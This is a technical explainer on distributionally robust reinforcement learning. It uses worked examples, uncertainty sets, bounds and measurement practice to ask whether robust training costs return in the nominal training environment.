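# Does distributionally robust reinforcement learning lower returns in the environment it was trained in?

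## What robust training optimises, and how its cost is measured

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Many agents learn in a simulator or on one particular machine and then operate in a slightly different environment. Distributionally robust reinforcement learning prepares for that difference by looking for the behaviour that earns the most reward in the worst case across a set of environments close to the training one. The resulting agent may earn less in the training environment because it guards against environments it never encounters.

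### A robot, a wet floor and a detour

Researchers usually describe an environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each possible next state after an action. "Markov" means these chances depend only on the current state and action.

Suppose a delivery robot starts at a door and has to reach its charging dock. It can drive straight across a wet floor, which takes one step and succeeds with probability 95%; otherwise, the robot slides under a shelf and stays stuck. It can also go around over the carpet, which takes two steps and always succeeds. Docking gives a reward of 10 and ends the task. All other rewards are zero.

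A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or probabilities over actions, to each state. The return of a policy is the sum of the rewards it collects, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. J(π, P) denotes the expected return of policy π under transition probabilities P. With γ = 0.9, the expected return is 0.9 × 0.95 × 10 = 8.55 for the wet floor and 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.10 for the carpet, so an ordinary agent learns to cross the wet floor.

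Many algorithms compare actions through an action-value function, or Q-function. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. For the best policy it satisfies the Bellman equation, which Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, take as the starting point for most learning algorithms:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′), where V(s′) is the highest Q-value available in s′.

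### The nominal model and the set around it

The transition probabilities of the training environment form the nominal model, P₀, which may be a factory-set approximation or a simulator of the real system (*Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning*, 2026). A robust method defines an uncertainty set around P₀ that contains every transition model within a distance ρ of it, called the radius. At ρ = 0 the set contains only P₀, so robust training becomes ordinary training. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) applies the limit to each state and action separately, an assumption called rectangularity that keeps the problem tractable.

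Three definitions of distance are common. Total-variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, so a total-variation set of radius 0.06 allows up to six percentage points of probability to move from good next states to bad ones. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(P/P₀), taken under P. It is infinite whenever P gives some probability to a next state that P₀ rules out, so a KL set contains no such model. In a contamination set, the next state follows P₀ with probability 1−ρ and can be anything with probability ρ. *Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022) recommends this set for systems exposed to random disturbances, attacks and outliers.

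Wang and Zou (2021), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, note that the contamination set lies inside the total-variation set of the same radius, so the worst case in the total-variation set is at least as bad. A KL set of radius ρ lies inside a total-variation set of radius √(ρ/2). A radius of 0.03 therefore represents quite different amounts of caution under KL and total variation, and is hard to interpret without knowing which distance was used.

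The meaning of "distributionally" has also changed. In *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Xu and Mannor (2010) defined the worst case over probability distributions on the unknown parameters and showed that the problem reduces to a standard robust MDP with a single uncertainty set. *First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust MDPs* (2020) still distinguishes this criterion from the standard robust MDP. More recent work, including *ORVIT* (2025), uses the term for sets of next-state distributions around a nominal model, which is now the common meaning.

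### The robust Bellman equation

Robust training changes one term of the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · min over P in U(s, a) of Σ P(s′) · V(s′)

The value of taking action a in state s is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows under the least favourable model. That model is the next-state distribution P in the uncertainty set U(s, a) that gives the lowest average of V over the next states. V(s′) is the value of the best action in s′ and is also calculated under the least favourable model from there on, so the pessimism compounds along a long route. An algorithm can start from any guess and apply the equation repeatedly, and each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

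The table applies the equation to the robot. In every robust row, the radius sets the worst-case chance of sliding on the wet floor at about 11%.

| Uncertainty set | Radius | Wet floor, worst case | Carpet, worst case | Robust choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 0 | 8.55 | 8.10 | Wet floor |
| Kullback-Leibler | 0.03 | 8.00 | 8.10 | Carpet |
| Total variation | 0.06 | 8.01 | 7.16 | Wet floor |
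| Contamination | 0.06 | 8.04 | 7.16 | Wet floor |

The robot's route here depends as much on the shape of the set as on its size. The robot takes the detour over the carpet only under the KL set. It never gets stuck on the carpet in the nominal model, so it never gets stuck there in any model in the KL set. The other two sets include models in which it gets stuck on dry carpet 6% of the time at each of two steps, which makes the detour look worse than the wet floor.

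### The cost in the training environment

Let π₀ be the best non-robust policy and π_ρ the policy with the highest robust return, meaning the highest return under the worst model in the set. The training-environment cost is

C(ρ) = J(π₀, P₀) − J(π_ρ, P₀)

Both terms use the nominal model. Under the KL set the robot loses 8.55 − 8.10 = 0.45, about 5% of its return. Under the other two sets it loses nothing, because it still crosses the wet floor and earns 8.55 in training conditions, even though its robust return has dropped to about 8.0. The robust return is a pessimistic forecast, so a low one reduces the return in training conditions only if it changes what the agent does.

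The exact cost cannot be negative, since π₀ is by definition the best policy under P₀. Experiments give the measured cost, which is the same subtraction for two policies that an algorithm learned. Either policy may fall short of its own optimum, so the measured cost can be negative.

*Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) gives exact figures for how much return robust policies lose under the nominal model. In its numerical example, the best non-robust policy earns 100 under that model. Robust policies for one family of uncertainty sets earn 99.28, 98.53 and 97.81 at three settings. Those for a second family, which restricts how the transition probabilities may vary together, also earn 100 at all three settings.

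### Costs that are easy to mistake for it

Robust training may need more or less data than ordinary training. Chen and colleagues count the samples an algorithm needs to get close to the best robust return. With total-variation sets, the count is never higher than for ordinary reinforcement learning, up to constant and logarithmic factors, and once ρ is well above 1−γ it is lower by a factor of about ρ/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.1, robust training needs roughly a tenth as many samples. With sets based on the chi-squared divergence, another measure of distance, the count is higher than for ordinary reinforcement learning by at least about the same factor over that range. Both counts are for reaching a good robust return, so they don't measure how well the finished policy performs under P₀.

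The minimum in the equation also takes computing time. Taken literally, it is a search over all distributions on all states, for every state and action, at every update. For total-variation sets a mathematical equivalence, or dual, reduces the search to a single number α:

worst-case average = max over α of { average under P₀ of min(V, α) − ρ · (α − lowest V) }

For the robot on the wet floor, the best α is 10, which gives 9.5 − 0.06 × 10 = 8.9, and discounting reduces this to the 8.01 in the table. KL sets have a dual of the same kind. In *DR-SAC*, Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that running one such search per state and action was too slow for large problems, so they trained a single function to supply all the answers. They report a saving of over 80% in training time against an earlier robust method. The contamination set needs even less computation. Wang and Zou's update blends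 the value of the observed next state with the value of the worst state, and they prove that their algorithm converges as fast as ordinary Q-learning, within a constant factor.

The return an ordinary policy loses under shifted dynamics can be confused with the return a robust policy loses in its training environment. The "robustness gap" in *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2021) is the first kind of loss. The paper proves that in some problems the ordinary policy's worst-case return falls short of the robust policy's by an amount of order 1/(1−γ), which is as large as such a gap can get. *Optimality of Linear Policies in Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control* (2025), a study of a classical control problem, plots the two quantities separately against the radius. Its "nominal gap" corresponds to C(ρ), and its "worst-case gap" is the benefit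 of robustness under shifted dynamics.

### Other things called robustness

All of the above concerns changed dynamics, such as a floor that is more slippery than it was in training. With a dirty camera lens, the floor behaves as before, but the robot acts on a wrong estimate of where it is. An agent trained against false observations learns to rely less on its sensors. Any return it loses in clean conditions comes from that reduced reliance, so we can infer little from it about the effect of uncertainty sets over transitions.

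Attacks on actions are closer to changes in dynamics. If a fault replaces the robot's chosen action with another one 6% of the time, the resulting next-state probabilities belong to the contamination set of radius 0.06. That set also contains models that no such fault could produce, so training only against faulty motors protects against much less than training against the whole set. An unreliable teammate looks like a change in dynamics to any single robot, although the transition probabilities for the team's joint action stay the same. Teams whose members see only part of the state need a separate formal model, the Dec-POMDP.

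Papers also differ in how they treat rewards. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* gives rewards a radius separate from the one for transitions, whereas Cui and colleagues hold rewards fixed. In *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards* (2024), "contamination" means that an adversary alters a fraction of the rewards while the agent is learning. *ORVIT* treats corruption-robust learning as a separate problem, because distributional robustness concerns a shift in the environment at test time.

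Published figures often mix these. Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, train with KL sets over transitions and then test on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with disturbances to its actions, observations and physics. These are sensible tests of general robustness, but only the disturbed physics matches what the method trained for, and none of them measures how much return the method loses in the training environment.

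### What a fair measurement needs

The return at zero shift, with every disturbance switched off, is essential for measuring any loss from robust training, but headline results often leave it out. Satheesh and colleagues report an average gain of 24.1% in return "under varying perturbations", and Cui and colleagues report up to 9.8 times the reward of the non-robust baseline under common perturbations. Neither number measures that loss. Training curves can also mislead, because some methods train against an adversary that alters the simulator's transitions, so the returns logged during training come from the altered environment. For an agent that learns from a fixed dataset, zero shift means a test in the environment that produced the data.

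Both agents also need the same task and the same training budget, in environment steps and in updates. At a fixed budget, a robust agent that needs more samples or computing to learn will have lower returns, even if its final policy would do as well as the standard agent's. Reporting returns at more than one budget helps to separate slower learning from a worse final policy.

Differences in tuning effort deserve more scrutiny than they usually get. The radius is an extra setting to tune, so if a team tries five radii and publishes the best result, the baseline should also get five attempts, using different learning rates or network sizes. The methods must also use the same policy class. Cui and colleagues point out that an earlier robust method was based on fitted Q-iteration, which learns deterministic policies and handles high-dimensional actions poorly, while theirs is based on soft actor-critic,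 which learns randomised policies. Comparing their method with fitted Q-iteration would credit robustness with the advantages of a better base algorithm. The cleanest control is to run the robust method's own code with the radius set to zero.

Chance also affects the comparison, because two runs of the same algorithm that differ only in their random seed can end with noticeably different returns. Suppose that returns vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 10% of the mean, and that each method gets five seeds. The standard error of the difference is then about 6%, which is larger than the 5% the robot lost by taking its detour. Reducing it to 2.5% would take 32 seeds per method.

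## What theory says about the cost when the problem is solved exactly

Theory can put limits on the cost C(ρ) if π₀ and π_ρ are exact solutions rather than learned approximations.

### Two bounds

Let R(π) be the robust return of a policy π. Two lines then bound the cost from below and above:

C(ρ) = J(π₀, P₀) − J(π_ρ, P₀) ≥ 0, because no policy earns more than π₀ under P₀.

J(π_ρ, P₀) ≥ R(π_ρ) ≥ R(π₀), and therefore C(ρ) ≤ J(π₀, P₀) − R(π₀).

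In the second line, the first inequality holds because P₀ is in the uncertainty set, so a policy's worst-case return is never higher than its nominal return. The second holds because π_ρ has the highest robust return. The cost is therefore at least zero and at most the difference between the non-robust optimal policy's nominal and worst-case returns. For the delivery robot with the KL set, crossing the wet floor has a return of 8.55 under the nominal model and 8.00 in the worst case, so the cost could be at most 0.55, and it was 0.45.

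Given the lower bound, if a robust policy beats a non-robust one in the training environment, either the non-robust policy was not optimal there or the difference is noise. The proof doesn't depend on how many agents there are or how much of the state they see, so it applies to teams as well as single agents.

A robust policy cannot beat the best non-robust policy, π₀, in the training environment if two conditions hold. First, both policies must come from the same set of permitted policies, since a robust agent with a memory could beat the best non-robust agent without one. Second, both must be judged by the return they were trained for. If agents train with a discount factor of 0.99 but the experimenters report total undiscounted reward, a robust policy can beat π₀ on the reported figure even if both are exact solutions, because π₀ is only guaranteed to be best for the discounted return.

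### A cost that arrives in a jump

In a simple example, an agent chooses once between two actions. The risky action gives a reward of 1 under the nominal model and 1−ρ in the worst case, while the safe action gives 0.8 under every model. A non-robust agent takes the risky action, and so does a robust agent as long as ρ is below 0.2. When ρ is above 0.2, the robust agent takes the safe action and gets 0.8 in the training environment instead of 1.

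| Radius | Robust choice | Training-environment cost | Upper bound on the cost | Gain in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Risky | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.21 | Safe | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | Safe | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The loss in training-environment return is zero up to a radius of 0.2, then jumps to 0.2 and stays there. Just past the jump, the loss almost reaches the upper bound, so no one can tighten that bound without assuming more about the problem. The trade-off is also worst there. At ρ = 0.21, the agent gives up 0.20 of return in the training environment to gain 0.01 in the worst case. In a problem with many states, the agent switches actions at different radii in different states, and the small jumps can look like a smooth curve.

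The example depends on the safe action being unaffected by the uncertainty. With a contamination set, if the worst outcome gives zero reward, both actions' worst-case values shrink by the same factor. The risky action is then worth 1−ρ and the safe one 0.8 × (1−ρ), so the agent never switches to the safe action and loses no return in the training environment at any radius. With these sets, robustness lowers that return only when decisions have delayed consequences.

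### Compromises between the nominal and the worst case

An agent that gives up 0.20 in nominal return to gain 0.01 in worst-case return is following its objective correctly, because that objective gives no weight to the nominal return. In *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, Xu and Mannor (2006) instead maximise λ times the nominal return plus 1−λ times the worst-case return, and look for the best policy at every λ between 0 and 1. Raising either return above what one of these policies achieves means lowering the other.

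When only the rewards are uncertain, parametric linear programming finds a best compromise between nominal and worst-case return for every λ in one pass. For discounted problems, Xu and Mannor describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. The nominal return is a linear function of these frequencies. The worst-case return also becomes linear, after some extra variables are added, if the possible rewards in each state form a region with flat faces and vary independently of those in other states. For each λ, some best compromise then lies at a corner of the region of feasible solutions. The algorithm starts at the corner for λ = 0, the purely robust policy, and moves to neighbouring corners as λ rises. A finite number of corners covers every λ, and although that number can in theory grow exponentially with the size of the problem, the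 method works well in practice.

Their example is a machine that becomes more expensive to run as it wears out. At each stage the owner either keeps it running or pays a fixed price to replace it, and the running costs are uncertain. At the non-robust end of the published curve, the total cost is 16.79 under the nominal model and 29.28 in the worst case. At the fully robust end, the figures are 18.76 and 25.68. Full robustness therefore raises the nominal cost by about 12% and lowers the worst-case cost by about 12%. Because both objectives are linear over the same region, an owner who starts from the non-robust policy gets the first reduction in worst-case cost for the smallest increase in nominal cost, and each further reduction of the same size raises the nominal cost by at least as much as the one before.

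Xu and Mannor use a small example to show why uncertain transitions are harder. An agent moves to state A or state B with equal probability. From A, it receives a reward of 10 under the nominal model but moves to state C in the worst case. From B, it always moves to C. In C, it can choose a certain reward of 5 or an action that gives 8 under the nominal model and 4 in the worst case. Nominal and worst-case returns are weighted equally.

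An agent that reaches C from B should gamble, because the gamble's nominal return of 8 and worst-case return of 4 add up to 12, while a certain 5 in both cases adds up to 10. An agent that reaches C from A should take the certain 5. Under the nominal model it would have collected 10 without reaching C, so its choice in C affects only the worst case, where 5 beats 4. The best compromise therefore depends on how the agent reached C. Algorithms that compute one best action per state can't find such a policy, and Xu and Mannor conclude that the problem may be intractable in general.

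The same numbers show what memory is worth here:

| Behaviour in C | Nominal return | Worst-case return |
|---|---|---|
| Always gamble | 9.0 | 4.0 |
| Always take the 5 | 7.5 | 5.0 |
| Gamble only after B | 9.0 | 4.5 |

The policy with memory gets half of the available protection without lowering its return in the training environment. A policy without memory can reach a worst-case return of 4.5 only by choosing at random in C, which lowers its nominal return to 8.25. Some of the nominal return lost to robustness in this problem is therefore due to restricting the agent to policies without memory.

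### Linear-quadratic control

With only two actions, the cost jumps. With continuous actions it can start close to zero and grow smoothly, and in linear-quadratic control it has an exact formula. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control*, study a system whose state x moves according to

x_{t+1} = A·x_t + B·u_t + w_t + δ_t

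Here u is the control input, w is random noise and δ is a push from an adversary. The goal is to keep the long-run average of xᵀQx + uᵀRu low, which penalises both states far from zero and large control inputs. The nominal model has no push. The robust controller is designed for an adversary who sees the state and the noise before pushing, and who is penalised θ² per unit of squared push. (Lee and colleagues write γ for θ, but this γ is not the discount factor.) As θ grows, the adversary pushes less and the robust controller approaches the ordinary one.

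Both controllers have the form u = K·x. If K₀ is the ordinary choice, any other stabilising K raises the nominal cost by exactly

Tr( Σ(K) · (K − K₀)ᵀ · (R + BᵀPB) · (K − K₀) )

where Σ(K) is the covariance of the state under K, and P is the matrix from which K₀ is computed. The difference K − K₀ enters twice, so a small adjustment to the controller costs very little. Lee and colleagues prove an upper and a lower bound on the loss, and both shrink in proportion to θ⁻⁴ once θ is large enough. For a weak adversary the size of the push is proportional to θ⁻², so the loss grows with the square of the push.

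In a one-dimensional example where A, B, Q, R and the noise variance all equal 1, the ordinary controller has K₀ = −0.618 and an average cost of 1.618. With θ² = 10, the robust controller has K = −0.667, so it corrects deviations a little harder. Its average cost under the nominal model is 1.625, about 0.4% higher than the ordinary controller's. With θ² = 20, the increase is about 0.1%.

The loss also depends on how easy the system is to control. Lee and colleagues' upper bound on the loss grows as the control input loses influence over parts of the state, and their lower bound is high when disturbances easily build up under the ordinary controller. They tested this on a two-variable system, varying how strongly the controlled variable influences the other. When the influence was weak, the ordinary and robust controllers had very different nominal costs, and the gap narrowed steadily as the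 influence grew. On a simplified flight model of a Boeing 747, the ordinary controller did best under plain random noise, for which it is optimal, and the robust controller performed comparably.

These results require linear dynamics, quadratic costs and an adversary with a limited budget. A robot that can fall over meets none of these conditions exactly, so the small losses here are weak evidence of how much return it would lose.

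### Contamination sets shorten the planning horizon

For contamination sets, the robust problem reduces to an ordinary one. In the worst case every disturbance leads to the worst state, so the robust Bellman equation, which Wang and Zou also use, becomes

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ(1−ρ) · Σ P₀(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) + γρ · min V

where min V is the value of the worst state. The last term is the same number for every state and every action. It lowers or raises all the Q-values together and never changes which action is best. Without it, the equation is the ordinary Bellman equation with the discount factor γ(1−ρ) in place of γ. The robust policy is therefore the policy that an ordinary agent would choose if it cared less about the future.

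To check this, let U solve the ordinary equation with the smaller discount factor, and try V = U + c for a constant c. The robust equation holds if c = γ(1−ρ)·c + γρ · min V, which has exactly one solution once min V is fixed. *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee* (2022) proves the equivalence in general and treats it as a sign that contamination sets have limited uses.

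The contamination row of the robot's table in the previous section is an example. With γ = 0.9 and ρ = 0.06, the smaller discount factor is 0.846. The wet floor is then worth 0.846 × 0.95 × 10 = 8.04 and the carpet 0.846² × 10 = 7.16, the same values as in that row.

*Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (2024) derives the smaller discount factor, γ(1−ρ), by assuming a fail state that gives no reward and that the agent can never leave. This makes the worst-state term zero. According to the paper, the original discount factor, γ, still applies when the policy is tested. The agent loses return because it plans with γ(1−ρ) but is evaluated with γ.

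An agent with discount factor γ effectively looks about 1/(1−γ) steps ahead. For γ = 0.99 that is 100 steps. The horizon falls to about 50 steps at ρ = 0.01 and to about 9 at ρ = 0.1. Suppose the agent can have a reward of 1 now or a reward of 10 in 50 steps:

| Radius | Horizon in steps | Planned value of the later reward | Choice | Training-environment cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 6.05 | Wait | 0 |
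| 0.01 | about 50 | 3.66 | Wait | 0 |
| 0.1 | about 9 | 0.03 | Take 1 now | 5.05 |

At ρ = 0.1, the agent loses more than 80% of the return it could have had. The radius applies at every step, so the chance of getting through 50 steps without a disturbance is only 0.5%. The agent loses little or nothing at the same radius in tasks where all the rewards come quickly.

The loss in return doesn't have to rise with the radius. Suppose one plan gives a reward of 15.5 after one step, while another gives 5.7 immediately and 10 after two steps. With γ = 0.99, the second plan is better by about 0.16. At ρ = 0.1, the robust agent chooses the first plan because the delayed reward of 10 has lost too much of its value. At ρ = 0.5, both delayed rewards have shrunk so much that the immediate 5.7 makes the second plan the better choice again. The loss therefore goes from zero to 0.16 and back to zero as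 the radius grows, so a similar dip and recovery in an experiment's returns isn't necessarily noise.

The equivalence between robust training and a smaller discount factor can fail when actions can end the episode early. The worst-state term is harmless only if the agent collects it equally often whatever it does, and an agent that stops no longer collects it. Suppose an agent loses 1 reward per step while it continues, or can lose 20 once and stop. With γ = 0.99, continuing forever loses a discounted total of 100, so the agent should stop. With the smaller discount factor for ρ = 0.1, continuing appears to lose only about 9, so the agent should continue. The true robust agent stops. Its worst state is the one it is already in, so a disturbance leaves it there and continuing still loses 100. Using the smaller discount factor would therefore predict that robustness lowers the training-environment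 return by 80, when it doesn't lower it at all. If the worst state is a fail state worth zero, the term vanishes and the smaller discount factor is safe to use.

This also bears on the multi-agent evidence. *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (Qu, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that robust teams need not lose return in the environment they trained in. It removes the worst-state term by assuming a fail state or a lowest value of zero. Its contamination algorithms then multiply the value of the next step by γ(1−ρ), and in that respect they are ordinary team algorithms with a smaller discount factor. The assumption doesn't hold in the paper's building-control task, where rewards are never positive and the lowest value is therefore below zero. That should not change the best actions, since every episode lasts 288 steps whatever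 the agents do. The paper's total-variation algorithms don't reduce to a smaller discount factor, and they learn an additional function to find the worst case.

### Robustness as regularisation

Many other uncertainty sets are equivalent to a penalty on the ordinary objective. Machine-learning researchers call such penalties regularisation and commonly use them to stop a model from fitting its data too closely. Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, prove that a policy's worst-case value equals its value under the nominal model when a suitable penalty is subtracted in every state. The algorithm therefore does not have to search for the worst model at each update.

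The simplest case is uncertainty about the rewards. Suppose the vector of rewards for the actions in a state can differ from its nominal value by a Euclidean distance of at most α. The worst case then lowers the expected reward by α times the square root of the sum of the squared action probabilities. The square root is 1 for an agent that always takes the same action and 0.71 for one that splits evenly between two, so the penalty is smaller when the agent randomises. If two actions have nominal rewards of 1 and 0.8 and α is 0.5, the robust agent takes the better action only about 65% of the time. Compared with always taking the better action, this raises its worst-case expected reward from 0.50 to 0.56 and lowers its expected reward in the training environment by 0.07.

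Randomising over actions helps here because the adversary has one budget for all the actions in a state. Under rectangularity, the adversary can lower the reward of each action separately, so the agent gains nothing by randomising.

When the transitions are uncertain, Derman and colleagues find that the penalty also depends on the value function. For contamination sets, the robust equation is the ordinary Bellman equation at the original γ minus γρ times the gap between the average value of the next state and the value of the worst state. The penalty is largest for actions whose next states have the highest average value, so the agent gives more weight to immediate rewards. *Efficient Policy Iteration for Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization* (2022) groups the terms differently, keeping the smaller discount factor, γ(1 − ρ), and treating only the worst-state term as the penalty.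 That term doesn't depend on the policy, so the best policy remains deterministic.

When the problem is solved exactly, a penalty can lower the nominal return but cannot raise it, because there are no estimation errors to correct. An agent that learns from limited data makes such errors, and a penalty or a shorter horizon can sometimes reduce them enough to improve the policy in the training environment.

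## Why single-agent robust methods often give up return where they were trained

A robust policy can match the best non-robust one in the training environment, but several features of the usual methods make a loss likely. Four are part of the objective: the rectangularity assumption, an uncertainty set whose radius is too large, the inclusion of models that could never occur, and the lack of any weight on the nominal return. The losses they cause would remain even with unlimited data and a perfect optimiser. Robust problems can also be harder to learn than ordinary ones, but the losses from this shrink as the agent gathers more data.

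### Bad luck at every step

Suppose a ten-step plan earns an undiscounted reward of 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise. No step fails in the training environment, but the uncertainty set lets each step fail with probability 0.05. A safe alternative earns 0.8 under every model.

Rectangularity allows all ten steps of the plan to have their worst-case success probability of 0.95 at once, so the plan's worst-case chance of success is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. The robust agent therefore chooses the safe alternative and earns 0.8 in the training environment, where the plan would have earned 1. If only one step could deviate from the nominal model, the plan's worst-case chance of success would be 0.95, and the agent would choose the plan.

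| Steps that can deviate | Plan, worst case | Robust choice | Training-environment cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | Plan | 0 |
| 1 | 0.95 | Plan | 0 |
| 4 | 0.81 | Plan | 0 |
| 5 | 0.77 | Safe alternative | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.60 | Safe alternative | 0.20 |

Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, argue that parameters rarely all take their worst values at once, so they cap the number of deviations at D. Setting D to zero gives ordinary training, and setting it to the number of steps restores the rectangular set.

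The difficulty of the capped problem depends on what the agent can observe. In one version, the adversary picks the deviating states in advance and the agent never finds out which they are. Mannor and colleagues prove that this version is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves all large cases efficiently. In the other version, the adversary decides as the agent moves along, and the agent observes each deviation after it happens. The agent can then treat the number of deviations left, d, as part of the state and work backwards from the final step:

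V(s, d) = max over a of min{ nominal value of a with d left, worst-case value of a with d − 1 left }

At each step the adversary either saves its budget of D deviations or spends one, and the computing time grows in proportion to D. Mannor and colleagues also give a formula for how many deviations to expect. If each of 100 steps deviates independently with probability 0.05, there will be at most 11 deviations with 95% confidence, but a rectangular set allows all 100 steps to deviate.

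The method was tested on a simulated shop that orders stock every day for 100 days. About ten customers come on a normal day, and 20 arrive at once on a rush day. When the cap on how many rushes the plan prepared for was near the expected number, the shop did about as well as one whose plan already accounted for them. Preparing for no rushes or for one every day gave worse results. Because rushes occurred in these simulations, the results show that a sensible cap helps under shifted dynamics, but not how much return it saves under the nominal model.

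The agent must also be able to recognise a deviation. A storm or a market crash is easy to notice, but Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, questions how an agent that sees only states could tell which model produced an unlucky outcome. The same limitation affects k-rectangular sets, which generalise the cap. The deviations seen so far determine which set of models is possible for the remaining steps, and there are at most k such sets. A cap of D deviations gives k = D + 1.

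In *Robust Markov Decision Process*, Goyal and Grand-Clément instead assume that every next-state distribution is a fixed, known mixture of a few underlying distributions, called factors, and that only the factors are uncertain. A change in one factor then affects many states together. Grand-Clément's later notes show that this usually doesn't prevent every state from being at its worst at once. If rewards don't depend on the next state, a factor set has the same worst-case return, for every policy without memory, as the rectangular set that allows the same transitions for each state and action. This is because the worst version of a factor is the one that leads to the lowest-value states, and it is the worst for every state that uses the factor, so the adversary gains nothing from choosing separately for each state.

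In the 2018 numerical example, the policies for factor sets lost no nominal return. If the rewards there meet Grand-Clément's condition, this was because the sets allowed a narrower range of transitions in each state, not because they ruled out unfavorable transitions in several states at once.

Linking states does help when conditions that hurt the agent in one state help it in another. A drone that flies out and back in a steady wind has a headwind on one leg and a tailwind on the other, but a rectangular set includes the case of a headwind on both. Linked sets also let an agent learn from experience at test time. In a two-state example from Grand-Clément's notes, the agent bets on the next state, and the same unknown probability governs every transition. The best policy without memory guarantees an average of −1/3 per step, while a policy that watches one transition and then commits to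 a bet guarantees −1/4 per step from the third step on. With a rectangular set, memory can't improve the guarantee, because some policy without memory is always optimal.

Designers keep rectangularity mainly because the alternatives are hard to compute. Grand-Clément's notes show that, in a precise sense, the robust Bellman equation needs it. A partial remedy is to keep the states separate but link the actions within each state. Kumar, Derman and colleagues (2023) note in *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* that treating every state and action separately leads to more conservative strategies. For general convex sets, treating actions separately saves computing time, because linking A actions makes a policy update take about A² times as long. For ball-shaped sets around the nominal model, however, they derive an update that takes the same time whether or not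 the actions are linked, and no longer than a non-robust update, so there is little computational reason to treat the actions separately.

### A radius wider than the real shift

Most algorithms, including *ORVIT*, take the radius as an input, so someone has to choose it, often without any measurement of how the test environment will differ. A larger radius raises the upper bound on how much return can be lost in the training environment, so overestimating the radius allows a larger loss.

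Designers can use statistics to choose the uncertainty set instead of guessing. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem, 2010) uses a confidence region as the set and finds the policy with the highest worst-case return over it. The policy then achieves at least that return with confidence of at least 1 − β, where β is the error rate the designer accepts. The true confidence can be much higher, because the guarantee covers only the cases in which the region contains the true model, and a policy can also reach its worst-case return under many models outside the region. A smaller region might therefore give the same protection.

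The ten-step plan shows how wide such a region can be. Suppose an agent has tried each step 100 times without a failure and wants to be 95% sure about all ten steps together. A standard approach allows each step an error rate of 0.5%. Each step's failure probability could then be as high as 5.2%, which gives the plan a worst-case success rate of 0.59, so the agent takes the safe alternative. But the same data amount to 100 successful runs of the whole plan, which show with the same 95% confidence that it succeeds at least 97% of the time. The agent gives up 0.20 of return because it combined ten separate limits.

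Confidence regions are also unsuitable for handling a change of environment, because they measure only how uncertain the agent is about the environment that produced its data. With more data, the region shrinks towards the nominal model, but the difference between a simulator and a real robot stays the same. To set a radius that covers that difference, a designer needs evidence from outside the training environment, such as friction measurements from several real machines.

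Setting a cap on deviations requires the same kind of evidence. In Mannor and colleagues' simulation, a cap near the expected number of rushes worked well, but a designer can only set such a cap by knowing roughly how often rushes happen. Mannor and colleagues nevertheless count it as an advantage that their method requires no information about distributions.

### Models that could never occur

A set defined only by distance can include physically impossible models. For example, a total-variation set around a walking robot's dynamics includes models in which the robot goes from standing to lying on its back within a hundredth of a second. A contamination set includes models in which the robot jumps to the worst state in the problem.

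The worst case tends to be such a model. For ball-shaped sets, Kumar and colleagues find that the worst-case model differs from the nominal one by a rank-one matrix. The adversary therefore shifts the next-state probabilities in the same direction from every state, towards low-value states and away from high-value ones, and only the strength of the shift varies. The shift doesn't depend on whether the agent could physically get from its current state to the low-value ones.

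KL sets avoid part of the problem because they contain no transition that the nominal model rules out. The ten-step plan never fails in training, so its worst-case success rate is 1 under a KL set of any radius, and the agent gives up no return. But if the plan can fail in reality and the simulator leaves those failures out, a KL set doesn't protect against them. To prepare for events missing from the simulator, a designer has to add them, and a total-variation set adds all of them, including those that can't happen in reality.

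Listing the plausible alternatives by hand is more precise. In the simulated shop, each day's set contains just two models, a normal day and a rush. For a robot, the set can cover a range of friction coefficients or payloads, with a physics engine calculating the transitions for each value. But the designer then needs to know in advance which quantities might change. Parameters like friction also affect many states at once, so the set is no longer rectangular and the computational difficulties come back.

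### No weight on the training environment

Even with a well-chosen uncertainty set, the standard robust objective gives the nominal model no special weight, although that model may describe 99% of the conditions the agent will face. *First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust MDPs* attributes the conservative policies that robust methods often compute to this lack of information about how likely each model is.

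Soft-robust objectives replace the minimum with an average. The designer gives each model a probability, and the agent maximises its expected return over them. Suppose there are only two models of the ten-step plan, the nominal one and one in which every step fails 5% of the time. The agent follows the plan if the nominal model's probability is a little more than half.

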